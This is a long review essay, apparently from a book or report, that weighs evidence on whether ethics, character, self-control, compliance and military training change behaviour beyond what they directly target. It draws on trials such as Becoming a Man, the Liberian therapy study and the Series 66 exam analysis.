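### Practising a capacity or learning a method

Other programmes teach people what to do when they are tempted. For example, a preschooler can learn to find a marshmallow less tempting by thinking of it as a cloud. *Self-control interventions for children under age 10 for improving self-control and delinquency* (Piquero, Jennings and Farrington, 2010) reviewed programmes meant to improve young children's self-control. According to Friese and colleagues, a 2016 update by Piquero and others found that such programmes improved self-control by 0.32 standard deviations and reduced delinquency by 0.27.

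Friese and colleagues suggest that practice without strategies may be less effective. The averages alone only weakly support this, since 0.32 is hardly more than the uncorrected 0.30 for practice. The comparison is also uneven, because the programmes involved children and adolescents, while the practice trials involved adults, mostly students. The reduction in delinquency is more impressive than a better score on a handgrip test, but it may not be spillover, because a programme for badly behaved children may work on their behaviour directly. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, reports that the reduction was smaller in studies with mostly male participants.

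People with good self-control may not spend much time resisting temptation, which is a better reason to favour methods. Miles and colleagues cite research in which people who scored high on self-control reported resisting fewer temptations, apparently because they felt or encountered fewer. Someone who leaves her phone in another room while she works doesn't need a strong will to ignore it. *The fable of state self-control* (2024) similarly argues that the benefits of trait self-control come from something other than momentary acts of restraint. If so, practising restraint would not give people what makes the trait valuable, even if it made them better at restraint.

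The two approaches should also differ in how far their benefits spread. Practice should help with every temptation if it strengthens a general capacity, while a method should help only where it applies and people remember to use it. Putting a phone in another room may help a student finish an essay, and he can do the same with biscuits, but it won't help when a friend insults him. This limited spillover is close to Thorndike's theory, with the method as the shared element. To compare the approaches fairly, researchers would need to randomly assign similar people to equal amounts of practice or strategy teaching and test both groups on the same unfamiliar temptations.

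## Does moral and character education change conduct outside the lesson?

Teachers usually hope that lessons on honesty or kindness will affect what pupils do when no teacher is watching, including in situations the lessons didn't cover. Hartshorne and May found that children who cheat in one setting often don't in another, which gives some reason to doubt that the lessons will have such a broad effect. The most useful tests are trials that use records such as shop receipts and arrests, not just questionnaires.

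### One class on eating meat

Until recently there was hardly any evidence on whether university ethics classes change students' behaviour. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. They suggested that the classes had no overall effect, but four studies are too few to be conclusive.

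*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a trial with 1,332 students on four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. One group read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant, and could watch a short film that included footage of factory farms. The other group did the same with an article arguing that people should give money to charity instead of spending it on luxuries. Cokelet and Singer expected the first group to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

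They obtained receipts for 495 students who paid for food on campus with their student cards. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which leaves out most small snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had discussed meat and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Only one student seemed to have become a vegetarian, so the fall came mostly from many people eating slightly less meat.

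The researchers could not fully randomize which discussion students joined, and the teaching assistants who volunteered to teach about meat were all vegetarians. Students also received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and in each group, 10% of those who used it bought a vegetarian meal. But only a third of the students used the voucher, so this comparison could have missed an effect as large as the one in the receipts.

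A second trial, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), makes the result more convincing. The teaching assistants had a variety of diets, and meat fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases among students who took the courses, but did not fall among those who had not. Half the discussion groups watched the film, which made no detectable difference to students' opinions or to whether they pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day.

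It is less clear how long the effect lasts. In the first trial it lasted at least several weeks. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe a trial at Occidental College in which economics students heard about meat's effects on the climate and health. The share of their meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

### Did the class change anything else?

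After the first trial, the two groups gave similar answers to questions about casual sex and illegal music downloads, which suggests that thinking about meat did not make students stricter about other things. But both groups had discussed ethics, so if any ethics class makes people more scrupulous in general, comparing them would not reveal it.

The lesson on charity did not have its intended effect on students' plans. Students who had read the argument against luxuries were 0.25 standard deviations less inclined than the meat group to say they would avoid spending a lot on them. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that these students may have resented the challenge or come to count more things, such as restaurant meals, as luxuries.

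The meat lesson may have worked better than the charity lesson because students who decide to eat less meat can act on that decision every lunchtime, with the alternative on the same menu. Giving up luxuries is a bigger sacrifice, and it is harder to tell when one has done it. The meat lesson may also have worked without changing many students' opinions. A week later, 43% of the meat group and 29% of the charity group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, but students' opinions on this were only weakly correlated with what they bought (*r* = −0.13).

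### Do ethics professors behave better?

Perhaps a single class is too short to change someone's character. If so, people who have studied ethics for decades should show the benefit. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, compared ethics professors with other philosophers on many kinds of conduct, including these:

| Conduct | Ethicists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Did not answer an email that appeared to come from a student | 38% | 41% |
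| Did not pay the fee for a conference they spoke at | 26% | 24% |
| Left a cup behind in a conference room | 17% | 18% |
| Had eaten the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% |
| Had not given blood recently | 87% | 86% |
| Gave less than 3% of their income to charity | 34% | 58% |

The first three rows come from direct observation or records, and the rest come from the professors' own reports. Across 17 measures and about 18,000 observations, ethicists fell short of the usual standard 20.8% of the time and other philosophers 21.1% of the time. Ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries.

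A direct test did not confirm the apparent exception for charity. Schwitzgebel and Rust promised some professors that they would donate $10 to charity for each survey returned. Ethicists replied at the same rate with or without the promise (59%), while other philosophers replied somewhat more often with it.

Ethicists differed from professors outside philosophy much more in their opinions than in their conduct. Regularly eating the meat of mammals was rated morally bad by 60% of ethicists and 19% of the non-philosophers. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the non-philosophers.

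This is evidence against the idea that studying ethics makes people better in general, but it is weaker than a trial would be, because nobody randomly assigned these people to study ethics. Some may have taken it up because they found it hard to behave well. The other philosophers had probably studied some ethics too, so both groups may have changed as undergraduates, when they first met the arguments.

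### Programmes for whole schools

Schools usually teach character more broadly, with lessons, rules and activities that run for years. The largest American test followed pupils from third to fifth grade in 84 schools. Researchers randomly assigned each school to run one of seven programmes or continue as usual. The programmes' goals included preventing violence, encouraging tolerance and promoting community service.

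*Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (Ruby and Doolittle, 2010) reports that seven programmes did not improve pupils' social and character development. In the combined analysis of all seven, 2 of 60 estimated effects were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 3. In the separate analyses of each programme, 16 of 420 effects were significant, nine beneficial and seven harmful, compared with about 21 expected by chance.

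The trial compared more character education with less, because the control schools also ran some character education activities, according to the Social and Character Development Research Consortium, which published the report. Linda McKay, an advocate who had advised the US government on its character education grants, told Education Week (2010) that such programmes need to involve staff, pupils and parents, and that she wanted more detail on how these groups had interacted. The seven programmes were already designed for whole schools, though a lack of involvement by these groups might explain why some schools did badly.

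Reviews of social and emotional learning, which teaches pupils to manage their feelings and get on with others, have been more favourable. A 2011 meta-analysis by Joseph Durlak and colleagues found that these programmes improved pupils' skills, behaviour and grades, and a much larger one by Christina Cipriano and colleagues in 2023 also found benefits on average. In Durlak's analysis, pupils gained most in the skills the lessons taught and much less in conduct. Many of the studies also relied on ratings by pupils or teachers who knew about the programme, so the gains may partly reflect changes in how they described pupils rather than in the pupils themselves.

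Some recent trials have found no benefit, or even harm. In MYRIAD, Willem Kuyken and colleagues randomly assigned British secondary schools to teach mindfulness or to continue with their usual social and emotional teaching. A year later, pupils taught mindfulness had no better mental health or well-being than the others. In Australia, an eight-week course called WISE Teens taught ordinary classes skills from a therapy for people with intense emotions. Immediately afterwards, they reported more anxiety and depression, and worse relationships with their parents, than pupils who had normal lessons. Most of the harm had faded six months later. Perhaps pupils who had been fairly content started to pay more attention to their bad moods.

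A trial in Zurich had a better result. Primary schools there taught PATHS, a programme in which children learn to recognize feelings and to stop and think before acting. Giuseppe Sorrenti and colleagues found that, more than a decade later, these children were more likely to have completed an academic high school and gone to university. They had also become less impulsive and disruptive, and their grades had improved, although their scores on standardized tests had not. An earlier follow-up had found little lasting effect on most measures of problem behaviour. Teachers may give better marks to pupils who disrupt lessons less, which could start a chain of events like the one suggested for the belonging exercises.

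### Slowing down before a fight

Becoming a Man, a programme for boys at schools in poor and violent parts of Chicago, also teaches people to stop and think. In the first activity, one boy holds a ball and another has 30 seconds to get it from him. Nearly all use force. The group leader then points out that nobody asked for the ball, and the boys who were holding it typically say they would have handed it over. University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Becoming a Man* describes another exercise, in which boys think about how a scowling stranger would look to a camera, because the stranger may be scowling about something else, such as a parking ticket.

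Heller, Shah and colleagues (2015), in *Thinking, Fast and Slow?*, tested the programme in two randomized trials, with 2,740 and 2,064 male pupils. Participants met once a week in small groups, for one school year in the first trial and two in the second. While the programme lasted, it reduced their arrests for violent crime by 45 to 50% and their total arrests by 28 to 35%. In the first trial, it also raised high-school graduation rates by 6 to 9 percentage points.

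These outcomes are very different from a classroom ball game. They also come from official records, although a boy who stays calm with the police might avoid arrest for an offense he committed.

Heller and colleagues think the boys were arrested less often because they learned to check what sort of situation they were in, which need not mean that they became kinder or more law-abiding. A boy who has to stand up to challenges on the street may react the same way when a teacher tells him to be quiet, and the programme may help him notice the difference. The programme does not tell him that fighting is always wrong, and its staff think some boys need to become more assertive.

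To test this explanation, the researchers had about half the boys in the second trial play a game in which a classmate seemed to treat them badly. Boys who had been in the programme took 80% longer to decide how to respond, but they retaliated about as much as the others. Surveys from the first trial provided no evidence that the programme worked by improving self-control, persistence or social skills, though fewer than half the boys answered them.

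The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Preventing Youth Violence* (2018) combined four trials with 9,804 pupils. Arrests for violent crime fell, while arrests for property and drug crimes hardly changed. We would expect roughly this pattern if the boys had acquired a habit of pausing, because pausing would reduce fights but not necessarily shoplifting or drug dealing, which people often plan. In the first trial, the reduction in arrests disappeared after the programme ended, which we would not expect from a lasting change of character.

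The combined results of all four trials are less impressive than those of the first two. The third and fourth trials found no statistically significant benefit, and in one of them the boys in the programme, if anything, did slightly worse. Across all four, the programme reduced violent-crime arrests by 19 to 37%, depending on when the researchers measured them, and only the larger figure was statistically significant. The University of Chicago Crime Lab has been unable to explain why the results differ. One possibility is that the schools with the worst results were better organized and in safer areas, so the boys there had fewer fights to avoid.

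### Therapy and cash in Liberia

A programme in Monrovia, Liberia, seems to have had a longer effect. In *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*, Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023) followed 999 men involved in crime and violence, whose average age was 25 when the study began. They randomly assigned the men to eight weeks of group therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither.

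The groups met three times a week for three or four hours. Their leaders were usually former fighters or criminals who had been through a similar programme. The men practised controlling their impulses, planning ahead and dealing with anger and threats. They acted out situations, did homework and tried the new behaviour in real settings. The leaders encouraged them to see themselves as ordinary members of society instead of outcasts.

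A control group was essential because even men who received nothing reported fewer thefts and robberies over time, down from 5.7 in a typical two weeks at the start of the study to 1.8 a year later. Blattman and colleagues think this was mainly regression to the mean, since they had recruited men whose lives were going especially badly at the time.

After ten years, the researchers interviewed 833 men, or 93% of those they believed to be alive. Men who had received therapy alone reported 54% fewer thefts and robberies than the control group, and those who had received therapy and cash reported 49% fewer. The effects below are in standard deviations relative to the control group.

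| Outcome after ten years | Therapy | Cash | Therapy and cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, violence and hostility | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| Abuse of a partner | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Use of alcohol and drugs | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Patience and planning for the future | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Law-abiding identity and values | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.10 |
| Mental health and self-regard | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.21 |

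In the group that received both therapy and cash, the effects on crime and violence, patience, and mental health were statistically significant at the 5% level. None of the other effects were, though the effect of therapy alone on crime and violence came close (*p* = 0.059).

These results were much better than experts expected. Thirty scholars who had cited the one-year results predicted the ten-year effects, and almost all of them expected therapy alone to have none. The benefits were concentrated among the quarter of men who had been most violent and criminal at the start. For them, therapy reduced the overall score by 0.91 standard deviations, and therapy with cash reduced it by 1.25. For the other men, the effects were close to zero.

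Stealing less often for ten years probably takes more than a habit of pausing, since pickpockets don't usually act in a rage. Greater patience is a plausible explanation, and the researchers measured it partly with games played for real money. The therapy was also meant to give the men a new identity, but that does not seem to be how it worked, although identity is hard to measure and a modest change could have gone unnoticed. There is also little sign that the men treated their partners better, but the researchers asked only four questions about that.

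The role of the cash is also uncertain. Most of the small businesses the men started with it failed within a year. Blattman and colleagues suggest that having some money for a few months helped the men keep practising what they had learned, because they could afford food and decent clothes without stealing. After one year, therapy with cash had worked much better than therapy alone (−0.25 against −0.08), but after ten years the two were too close to tell apart.

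The main weakness is that the men reported their own crimes. At the one-year follow-up, Liberian researchers got to know 240 of them over several days and asked about sensitive matters such as theft and marijuana use. Their conclusions matched the survey answers about 80% of the time, and treated men were not detectably more likely to hide things. This supports the one-year answers but doesn't show that the men were equally honest nine years later.

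### Can a good deed license a bad one?

All these programmes are based on the assumption that one kind of good conduct leads to more, or at least does no harm elsewhere. The theory of moral licensing predicts the opposite, that people who have done something good feel entitled to do something bad. In an influential experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller first gave some people a chance to reject sexist statements. Those people were then more willing to say that a job would suit a man better than a woman, apparently because they had already shown that they were not sexist.

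The evidence for licensing has weakened since then. Irene Blanken and colleagues failed in three attempts to replicate well-known experiments in which people became less generous or cooperative after writing about their own good qualities. Their later meta-analysis still found a small to moderate effect on average. But when Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed those data using two methods to correct for publication bias, the effect became much smaller with one and disappeared with the other.

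There was no sign of licensing in the Liberian trial either. Men who stole less did not report significantly more drug use or worse treatment of their partners. This is only an indirect test, because licensing experiments usually measure behaviour minutes after a good deed, and the men may not have thought of stealing less as a good deed. If licensing exists, it is probably too weak to cancel out the benefits of a programme that works.

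### A programme that did harm

Moral education can cause harm in other ways. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study began in Massachusetts in 1939 as an attempt to prevent delinquency among young boys. The researchers matched the boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which one would get help. Counsellors visited the boys chosen for help and their families for about five years on average. They gave advice, arranged tutoring and medical care, and sent many of the boys to summer camps.

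Joan McCord traced the men about 30 years after the programme ended. Those who had received help were about as likely as the others to have committed a crime, but more likely to have committed at least two. They were also more likely to show signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness, and more of them had died young. Yet most of the treated men who answered her questions said the programme had been helpful.

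She later suspected that the summer camps, where boys could impress one another by misbehaving, had caused the harm, because it appeared mainly among boys who went more than once. Boys were not assigned to camp at random, so those who went may have been heading for trouble anyway. Putting troubled young people together is not always harmful, since the programmes in Chicago and Monrovia both did so, but with a trained leader running each session and a task for the group. A later follow-up, after most of the men had died, found no difference in how long the two groups had lived, so at least that part of the harm may have been temporary or due to chance.

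### What the successful programmes had in common

The programmes that changed conduct outside the lesson mostly prepared people for situations they would recognize. The students who discussed meat had to choose whether to eat it at lunch, and the boys in Chicago soon met someone who seemed to be challenging them. The men in Monrovia practised in the places where they would need their new habits. By contrast, the seven American school programmes pursued broad goals such as tolerance and civic responsibility, and a nine-year-old may not notice when a situation calls for them. Thorndike would have expected this difference, because a lesson has more in common with a later situation when people have rehearsed for it.

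The people who benefited most tended to have the most room to improve. In Monrovia, the most violent quarter of the men got nearly all the benefit. Most third-graders already behave fairly well, so even a good programme could improve their average conduct only slightly.

Both explanations are largely guesswork, because they were proposed after the results were known and there are only a few programmes to compare. Several results also don't fit them. Becoming a Man used similar exercises in all four trials but did well in only two. WISE Teens taught specific skills but left pupils feeling worse for a time, and the boys in the Cambridge-Somerville study didn't improve even though they had plenty of room to. The researchers also measured different things, and receipts and police records may pick up changes that teachers' ratings miss.

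A better test would change one feature at a time. Researchers could give groups of high-risk boys the same number of sessions with the same leaders, and randomly assign half the groups to rehearse confrontations and the other half only to discuss them. If the benefit comes from rehearsal, the boys who rehearsed should have fewer arrests for violence. Researchers could also compare arrests for theft to see whether the benefit extends beyond violence.

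## Does ethics training at work reduce misconduct, and how far does the effect reach?

Ethics training at work could have three kinds of effect. After a course on bribery, staff may learn the rules, such as how expensive a gift they can accept. They may also pay fewer bribes. And they may stop padding their expense claims, which the course never mentioned. Only the change in expense claims would be spillover, but people arguing about whether ethics training "works" often don't distinguish between the three.

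### Learning the rules

Ethics instruction can fail even to teach employees the rules. In *Is Less More?*, Koebis, Oded and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,235 employees of an international technology company to read a 19-page anti-bribery policy, a two-page version, a one-page illustrated summary or nothing. The employees then answered questions about the rules and played a bribery game with real rewards. None of the documents improved their knowledge or made them less corrupt in the game.

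According to Radical Compliance's *Study*, a trade commentary on an earlier version of the paper, the company was about to introduce its first anti-corruption policy, and employees could read for as long as they liked. In one multiple-choice question, they had to pick the situation that was not a warning sign of bribery. People can probably answer questions like that with common sense, which may be why those who had read nothing did just as well.

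The documents didn't measurably improve employees' knowledge of the rules, so the trial can't show whether knowing them better would change what people do. Employees who thought bribery was normal were more likely to engage in it, and Koebis and colleagues conclude that people base their decisions on what they think is normal. But people who are willing to pay a bribe may also tell themselves that everyone does it.

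*Targeting Attitudes to Combat Sexual Harassment* (Folke, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that sexual harassment training teaches employees about the law and company policy, but that studies commonly find a backlash, in which the people most likely to harass others become more tolerant of harassment. A company that tested its staff only on the rules would miss this backlash and count the training as a success.

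### An exam with fewer questions on ethics

The best evidence that ethics training can change conduct at work comes from the Series 66, an American exam for investment advisers. Sutherland (2020), in *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*, explains that its ethics questions cover an adviser's duty to put clients' interests first. The rules questions cover matters such as record-keeping and when advisers may take possession of clients' money.

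Rules and ethics made up 80% of the Series 66 exam until the end of 2009. From January 2010 they made up 50%, and technical material made up the rest. The technical topics include financial ratios and inflation risk, according to the *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011) from NASAA, the association of securities regulators that designs the exam. *Yes, ethics can be taught* (Beasley, 2019) cites a guide that recommends 75 to 100 hours of preparation. If candidates divided their time in proportion to the marks, those who took the older exam spent roughly 23 to 30 more hours on rules and ethics.

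Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the older exam were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. The data covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives from 2007 to 2017. About 8% of people in these jobs have misconduct on their records, ranging from failing to explain a risk to theft.

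Nobody randomly assigned the exams, so different kinds of people may have taken each version. Someone who disliked ethics questions might have waited for the new exam. Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that such selection doesn't fully explain the result. They compared people at the same firm, so the result can't simply mean that people who took the older exam worked for more honest firms.

They also controlled for experience, since people who qualified earlier have usually worked for longer. This was possible because candidates had worked in the industry for an average of five years before passing, so two people with equally long careers might have taken different versions of the exam. Differences between generations are harder to rule out. Many people who qualified just before the change had worked through the financial crisis, which may have made them more cautious regardless of what the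 exam covered.

### From rules to theft

Beasley reports that people who had passed the older exam committed fewer thefts, forgeries and other acts that it did not directly address. MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019) reports a similar pattern for fraud, theft and deception. These findings suggest that the exam did more than teach rules, because learning rules should prevent technical breaches but not theft, which people already know is wrong.

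This is probably the best evidence that workplace training can reduce kinds of misconduct it doesn't cover. But the effect didn't have to spread far, because an adviser who forges a client's signature is breaking the duty to put clients first, which the exam did cover. Misconduct that involves no client, such as cheating on taxes, would be a stricter test.

Advisers who had passed the older exam also reacted differently to other people's misconduct. In 2016 the public learned that the bank Wells Fargo had opened millions of fake accounts to generate fees and meet sales targets. Among its advisers, those who had passed the older exam were the most likely to leave afterwards. Walsh reports in *Can ethics be taught?* that, across the industry, advisers who had passed the older exam were 6.5% more likely to leave a firm before it had a major scandal. That is a small difference, equivalent to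 about 106 departures where there would otherwise have been 100.

Resigning from a dishonest firm is very different from answering questions about record-keeping, so this may be spillover too, but it may also be self-interest. Sutherland suggests that ethics training can make advisers value their reputations more, and an adviser who cared about her reputation might leave a disgraced bank even if the fake accounts didn't trouble her.

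The exam had the largest effect on advisers who were new to the industry and had clean records. It had little or no effect on those with past misconduct or several years' experience, and a smaller effect at firms where misconduct was common. In Monrovia, by contrast, the most violent men benefited most from therapy. They spent eight weeks practising new behaviour, whereas exam candidates only have to study, which may not be enough to break an old habit.

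### Courses that wear off

According to Beasley, the exam's effect lasted for years. The effects of company courses may be much shorter. In *Does Compliance Training Decrease Corporate Misconduct?*, Park (2020) studied a large multinational's records of training and of allegations against employees. In-person training reduced misconduct, but only for two months, and there was no evidence that video training had an effect. Park infers that training can work when employees pay attention, but raises their awareness only temporarily.

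The training also reduced misconduct less where employees had more to gain from it, either because they were under heavy pressure to perform or because public enforcement was weak. If the training had made people more honest in general, it should have helped them resist at least some of that pressure. This and the rapid fading of the effect suggest that the training acted more as a reminder than as a change of character. Park's main result covers misconduct as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a course on bribery would also reduce expense fraud, for example.

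Police training in Ghana had a similar problem. Grabher-Meyer (2025), in *Anti-corruption and compliance policies*, describes a study in which integrity training had a long-term effect on traffic officers' attitudes to corruption and their individual behaviour. But its effect on outcomes in the field, such as the number of traffic violations sent to court, faded after three months. Court records are a useful measure because an officer who takes a driver's bribe usually doesn't send the case to court. As with the advisers, newcomers responded most, and junior officers accounted for the whole effect.

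The length of the training and the reason for taking it probably both matter. Exam candidates study for weeks because they can't get the qualification without passing, while employees may sit through a compliance course just to have attended it. Candidates also take the exam once, often early in their careers, when they may still be forming habits.

### A bribery game in Ukraine

Grabher-Meyer and three co-authors tested a more demanding course on Ukrainian law students, many of whom will soon be able to arrange bribes for clients. They offered six two-hour online sessions on ethics and corruption to 242 of 496 volunteers, chosen at random. Guest lawyers with a reputation for integrity described their careers, to show that honest people can succeed. Students rated the course 4.77 out of 5.

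More than six weeks later, 252 of the volunteers played a game in which a firm wanted a public contract. Each student learned how large a bribe the official would accept and decided whether to tell the firm. Students could also name a higher figure and keep the difference. If the firm paid, it won the contract, and another player, who represented society, lost half of their money.

About 55% of the untrained students were willing to arrange the bribe, and the offer of training changed this by one percentage point. It had no significant effect on students' attitudes to corruption either. The trial could have missed a moderate benefit, since it could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more, and nearly a quarter of the players offered the course attended none of it. By contrast, an ethics module for Indian business students had raised the share who behaved ethically in a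 similar experiment from 20% to 39%. In both cases the game tested the kind of misconduct the course covered, so even a large effect would not have shown that the training changed other kinds of behaviour.

The researchers also told some of the trained and untrained players that 75% of the people in their role had taken the course. The figures below are percentage-point differences from students who received neither the course nor this information.

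| | Change in first-year students willing to arrange a bribe | Change in older students |
|---|---|---|
| Offered the course | −15 | +12 |
| Told about others' training | −25 | +10 |
| Both | −21 | +17 |

Grabher-Meyer concludes that the course had no effect by itself, but that hearing about it made first-year students expect less corruption from others and so behave better. Their expectation was wrong, since the course had not changed the other people.

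The evidence for that idea is weak. The falls of 25 and 21 points were only marginally significant and, given margins of error of about 25 points, not much larger than the 15-point fall for the course alone. All three comparisons also depend on the same group of about 27 first-year students. If those students happened to be unusually willing to arrange bribes, all three treatments would look effective.

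### Harassment and its side effects

Sharma (2023) randomly assigned male college students in Delhi to classes on sexual harassment and then asked the women they studied with about their experiences. The women reported less harassment by classmates, and the reduction lasted up to three years. The classes did not improve the men's own attitudes. They had more effect on the men's perception of what others would disapprove of, so Sharma thinks the men behaved better mainly to avoid disapproval.

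The training also affected more than harassment. It caused a lasting fall in romantic relationships between classmates, which was unintended and not clearly a change for the better. Sharma's explanation is that when all the men are on their best behaviour, women find it harder to tell which of them are decent. A further experiment supported this.

Folke and colleagues tried a much lighter approach with 949 recruits at a Norwegian military boot camp. They randomly chose which rooms to treat, and recruits in those rooms learned two facts from a survey on their first day. The first was that more of the previous year's recruits agreed than disagreed that telling sexualized jokes can be called harassment. The second was that women received performance ratings similar to men's. They chose these facts to reduce sexual jokes and offensive comments about women's abilities, the two most common kinds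 of harassment at the camp.

Eight weeks later, treated recruits' tolerance of harassment was 0.23 standard deviations lower than other recruits'. One question in this measure asked whether sexualized jokes can be called harassment, so recruits may partly have been remembering what they had read. Women in treated rooms reported about a third less harassment by their roommates, but that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.37).

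This trial is unusual in comparing targeted with untargeted misconduct. The two kinds of harassment that the facts addressed fell more than the other kinds, as the specificity view predicts, though the estimates are too imprecise to rely on. Recruits in treated rooms also reported getting on better as a group, by a little under 0.2 standard deviations, which would be a benefit well beyond harassment if the result holds up.

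### When training produces more complaints

Training can change how often people report misconduct as well as how often they commit it. Suppose a company's staff commit 100 offences a year and colleagues report 30% of them, resulting in 30 complaints. A course then cuts the offences to 80 and raises the reporting rate to 40%. Complaints rise to 32, so the course appears to have made misconduct slightly worse.

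Folke and colleagues think something like this may have hidden part of their effect, because women who had learned to see jokes as harassment may have remembered more of them. To check, they described the same incident to all the recruits. Treated recruits were more aware that it was a problem, which suggests they would have been more willing to report such an incident. In an earlier experiment that Folke and colleagues cite, students who had watched a training video saw more harassment even in scenarios that contained none. FREE Policy Briefs' *Combating tolerance for sexual harassment with information* (2026) recommends that future trials account for this effect on reporting from the start.

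This matters more for some studies than for others. Sharma trained men and collected reports from women, so the training could not directly change what the women counted as harassment. It is also less of a concern in the adviser study, since clients probably don't know which exam their adviser passed. It is a greater concern for Park's data on allegations. If the training encouraged employees to speak up, it may have prevented more misconduct than the records show. But if it taught them how investigators catch people, some may have hidden their misconduct better.

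The same distortion can hide spillover or make it appear where there is none. A course on bribery that publicizes the company's hotline may bring in more complaints about bullying, even if bullying is falling. Or the course may frighten people into covering up all kinds of wrongdoing, and the company would think its staff had become more honest.

### The records a firm would need

Most large companies already know who took which course and when. To measure spillover, a company would also need its misconduct cases sorted by subject, by people who don't know which courses the employees involved had taken. It would need the date of each offence as well as the date someone reported it. If a course works for only two months and complaints take six months to arrive, the drop in complaints would appear only after the effect had ended.

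It would also need a way to find misconduct that doesn't depend on complaints. Auditors could check a random sample of expense claims in every office, and the company could record how many claims each employee made, since people who travel more have more chances to cheat. It would also have to track people who left. The adviser study suggests that ethics training makes people quicker to leave a bad employer, so comparing only those who stayed could make the training look less effective than it was.

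The company could then randomly assign its offices to a course on bribery, a course on expenses or an equally long course on something unrelated, such as first aid. If the bribery course has wider effects, auditors should find fewer false expense claims in those offices than in the first-aid offices. The expenses course would show how much direct training can reduce false claims. Data on bonuses and sales targets would show whether either effect persists under pressure.

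Few companies are large enough to run this test alone. Suppose 2% of employees would normally make a false claim each year and the bribery course cut that to 1.5%. The company would need about 10,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if people in the same office tend to behave alike.

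## Do military service and occupations change traits nobody set out to change?

Military service takes up most of a recruit's waking life for months, whereas a compliance course takes a few hours of an employee's year. The army decides when a recruit gets up, what he wears and whom he obeys. If intensive training changes traits it doesn't target, we should see this in recruits.

Armies try to make recruits disciplined and obedient, so a more punctual veteran is an intended result. Changes in kindness, political views or criminal behaviour are better evidence of spillover.

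### Soldiers and civilian servers in Germany

Until 2011, German men had to do military service, or civilian service if they objected to bearing arms. Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues (2012), in *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, followed young men who entered either kind of service after high school. While still at school, the future soldiers were already less agreeable, less neurotic and less open to experience than those who later chose civilian service.

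To allow for this, Jackson and colleagues matched 241 soldiers with 628 people in civilian service who started with similar personalities. *Be all you can be* (Fradera, 2012) reports that both groups became more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic, as people generally do in early adulthood. The groups differed only in agreeableness, which rose by 0.21 standard deviations among the soldiers and 0.32 among the civilians. The soldiers were still less agreeable five years after training, when they had gone on to college or jobs.

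The soldiers also became kinder, but more slowly than those in civilian service, and the gap of 0.11 is small. Military service may not have caused the gap, since civilian service often meant helping in hospitals or old people's homes, which could have made the civilians unusually agreeable.

*Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2015) failed to replicate this result in a national survey that included 129 men who did either kind of service between 2005 and 2009. The future soldiers again started out less agreeable, by 0.33 standard deviations compared with 0.29 in the original study. But their agreeableness then rose slightly while the civilians' fell slightly, and neither change was statistically significant. With so few men, the survey had only about a 10% chance of detecting a gap of 0.11, so it is weak evidence on whether the original effect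 was real. In both studies, most of the difference between soldiers and civilians existed before they served.

Swiss recruits seem to have changed in other ways. In *Personality Change Through Military Training in Switzerland*, Heitz, Annen and Bleidorn compared 1,191 soldiers with 441 civilians. During 18 weeks of basic training, the soldiers' extraversion, conscientiousness, emotional stability and self-esteem rose more than the civilians' did, and the two groups changed similarly afterwards. Armies try to teach conscientiousness, but the rise in extraversion may be spillover. It may also reflect soldiers seeing themselves more favourably, because their self-esteem rose too. Participation fell from 1,632 to 288 over the study, so the later results are much less certain.

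### How a draft lottery removes selection

Matching can only allow for differences that researchers have measured, but a lottery also balances, on average, the differences they haven't. For most of the twentieth century, Argentina drew a number from 1 to 1,000 for each possible combination of the last three digits of a man's identity number. The armed forces then called up men whose numbers were above a cut-off. Among men born in 1959, those who drew 1 to 319 were exempt. Because the draw was random, men who escaped the draft should have been, on average, no kinder or more honest beforehand than men who were called up.

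Luck did not fully decide who served, however. Some men with high numbers failed the medical examination, a few by faking an illness, and some with low numbers volunteered. Comparing those who served with those who didn't would therefore bring selection back in. Researchers instead compare everyone who drew a high number with everyone who drew a low one, and then scale up the difference:

effect of service = difference in the outcome ÷ difference in the share who served

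Galiani, Rossi and Schargrodsky (2011) used this method to study crime among men born from 1958 to 1962. Drawing a high number raised a man's chance of serving by 66 percentage points and his chance of having a criminal record by 0.18 points. Service therefore raised the share of men with a record by 0.27 points (0.18 / 0.66), from about 6.8% to 7.07%. This estimate applies to men who served because of their number, not to volunteers.

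The method relies on the draft number affecting crime only through military service. It would fail if, say, men became despondent or learned to cheat the medical board because they drew high numbers. Galiani and colleagues checked this with men born in 1976, who drew numbers but never served because Argentina ended conscription before their turn. Those with high numbers were no more likely to have a criminal record than those with low numbers.

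### Does conscription make men more criminal?

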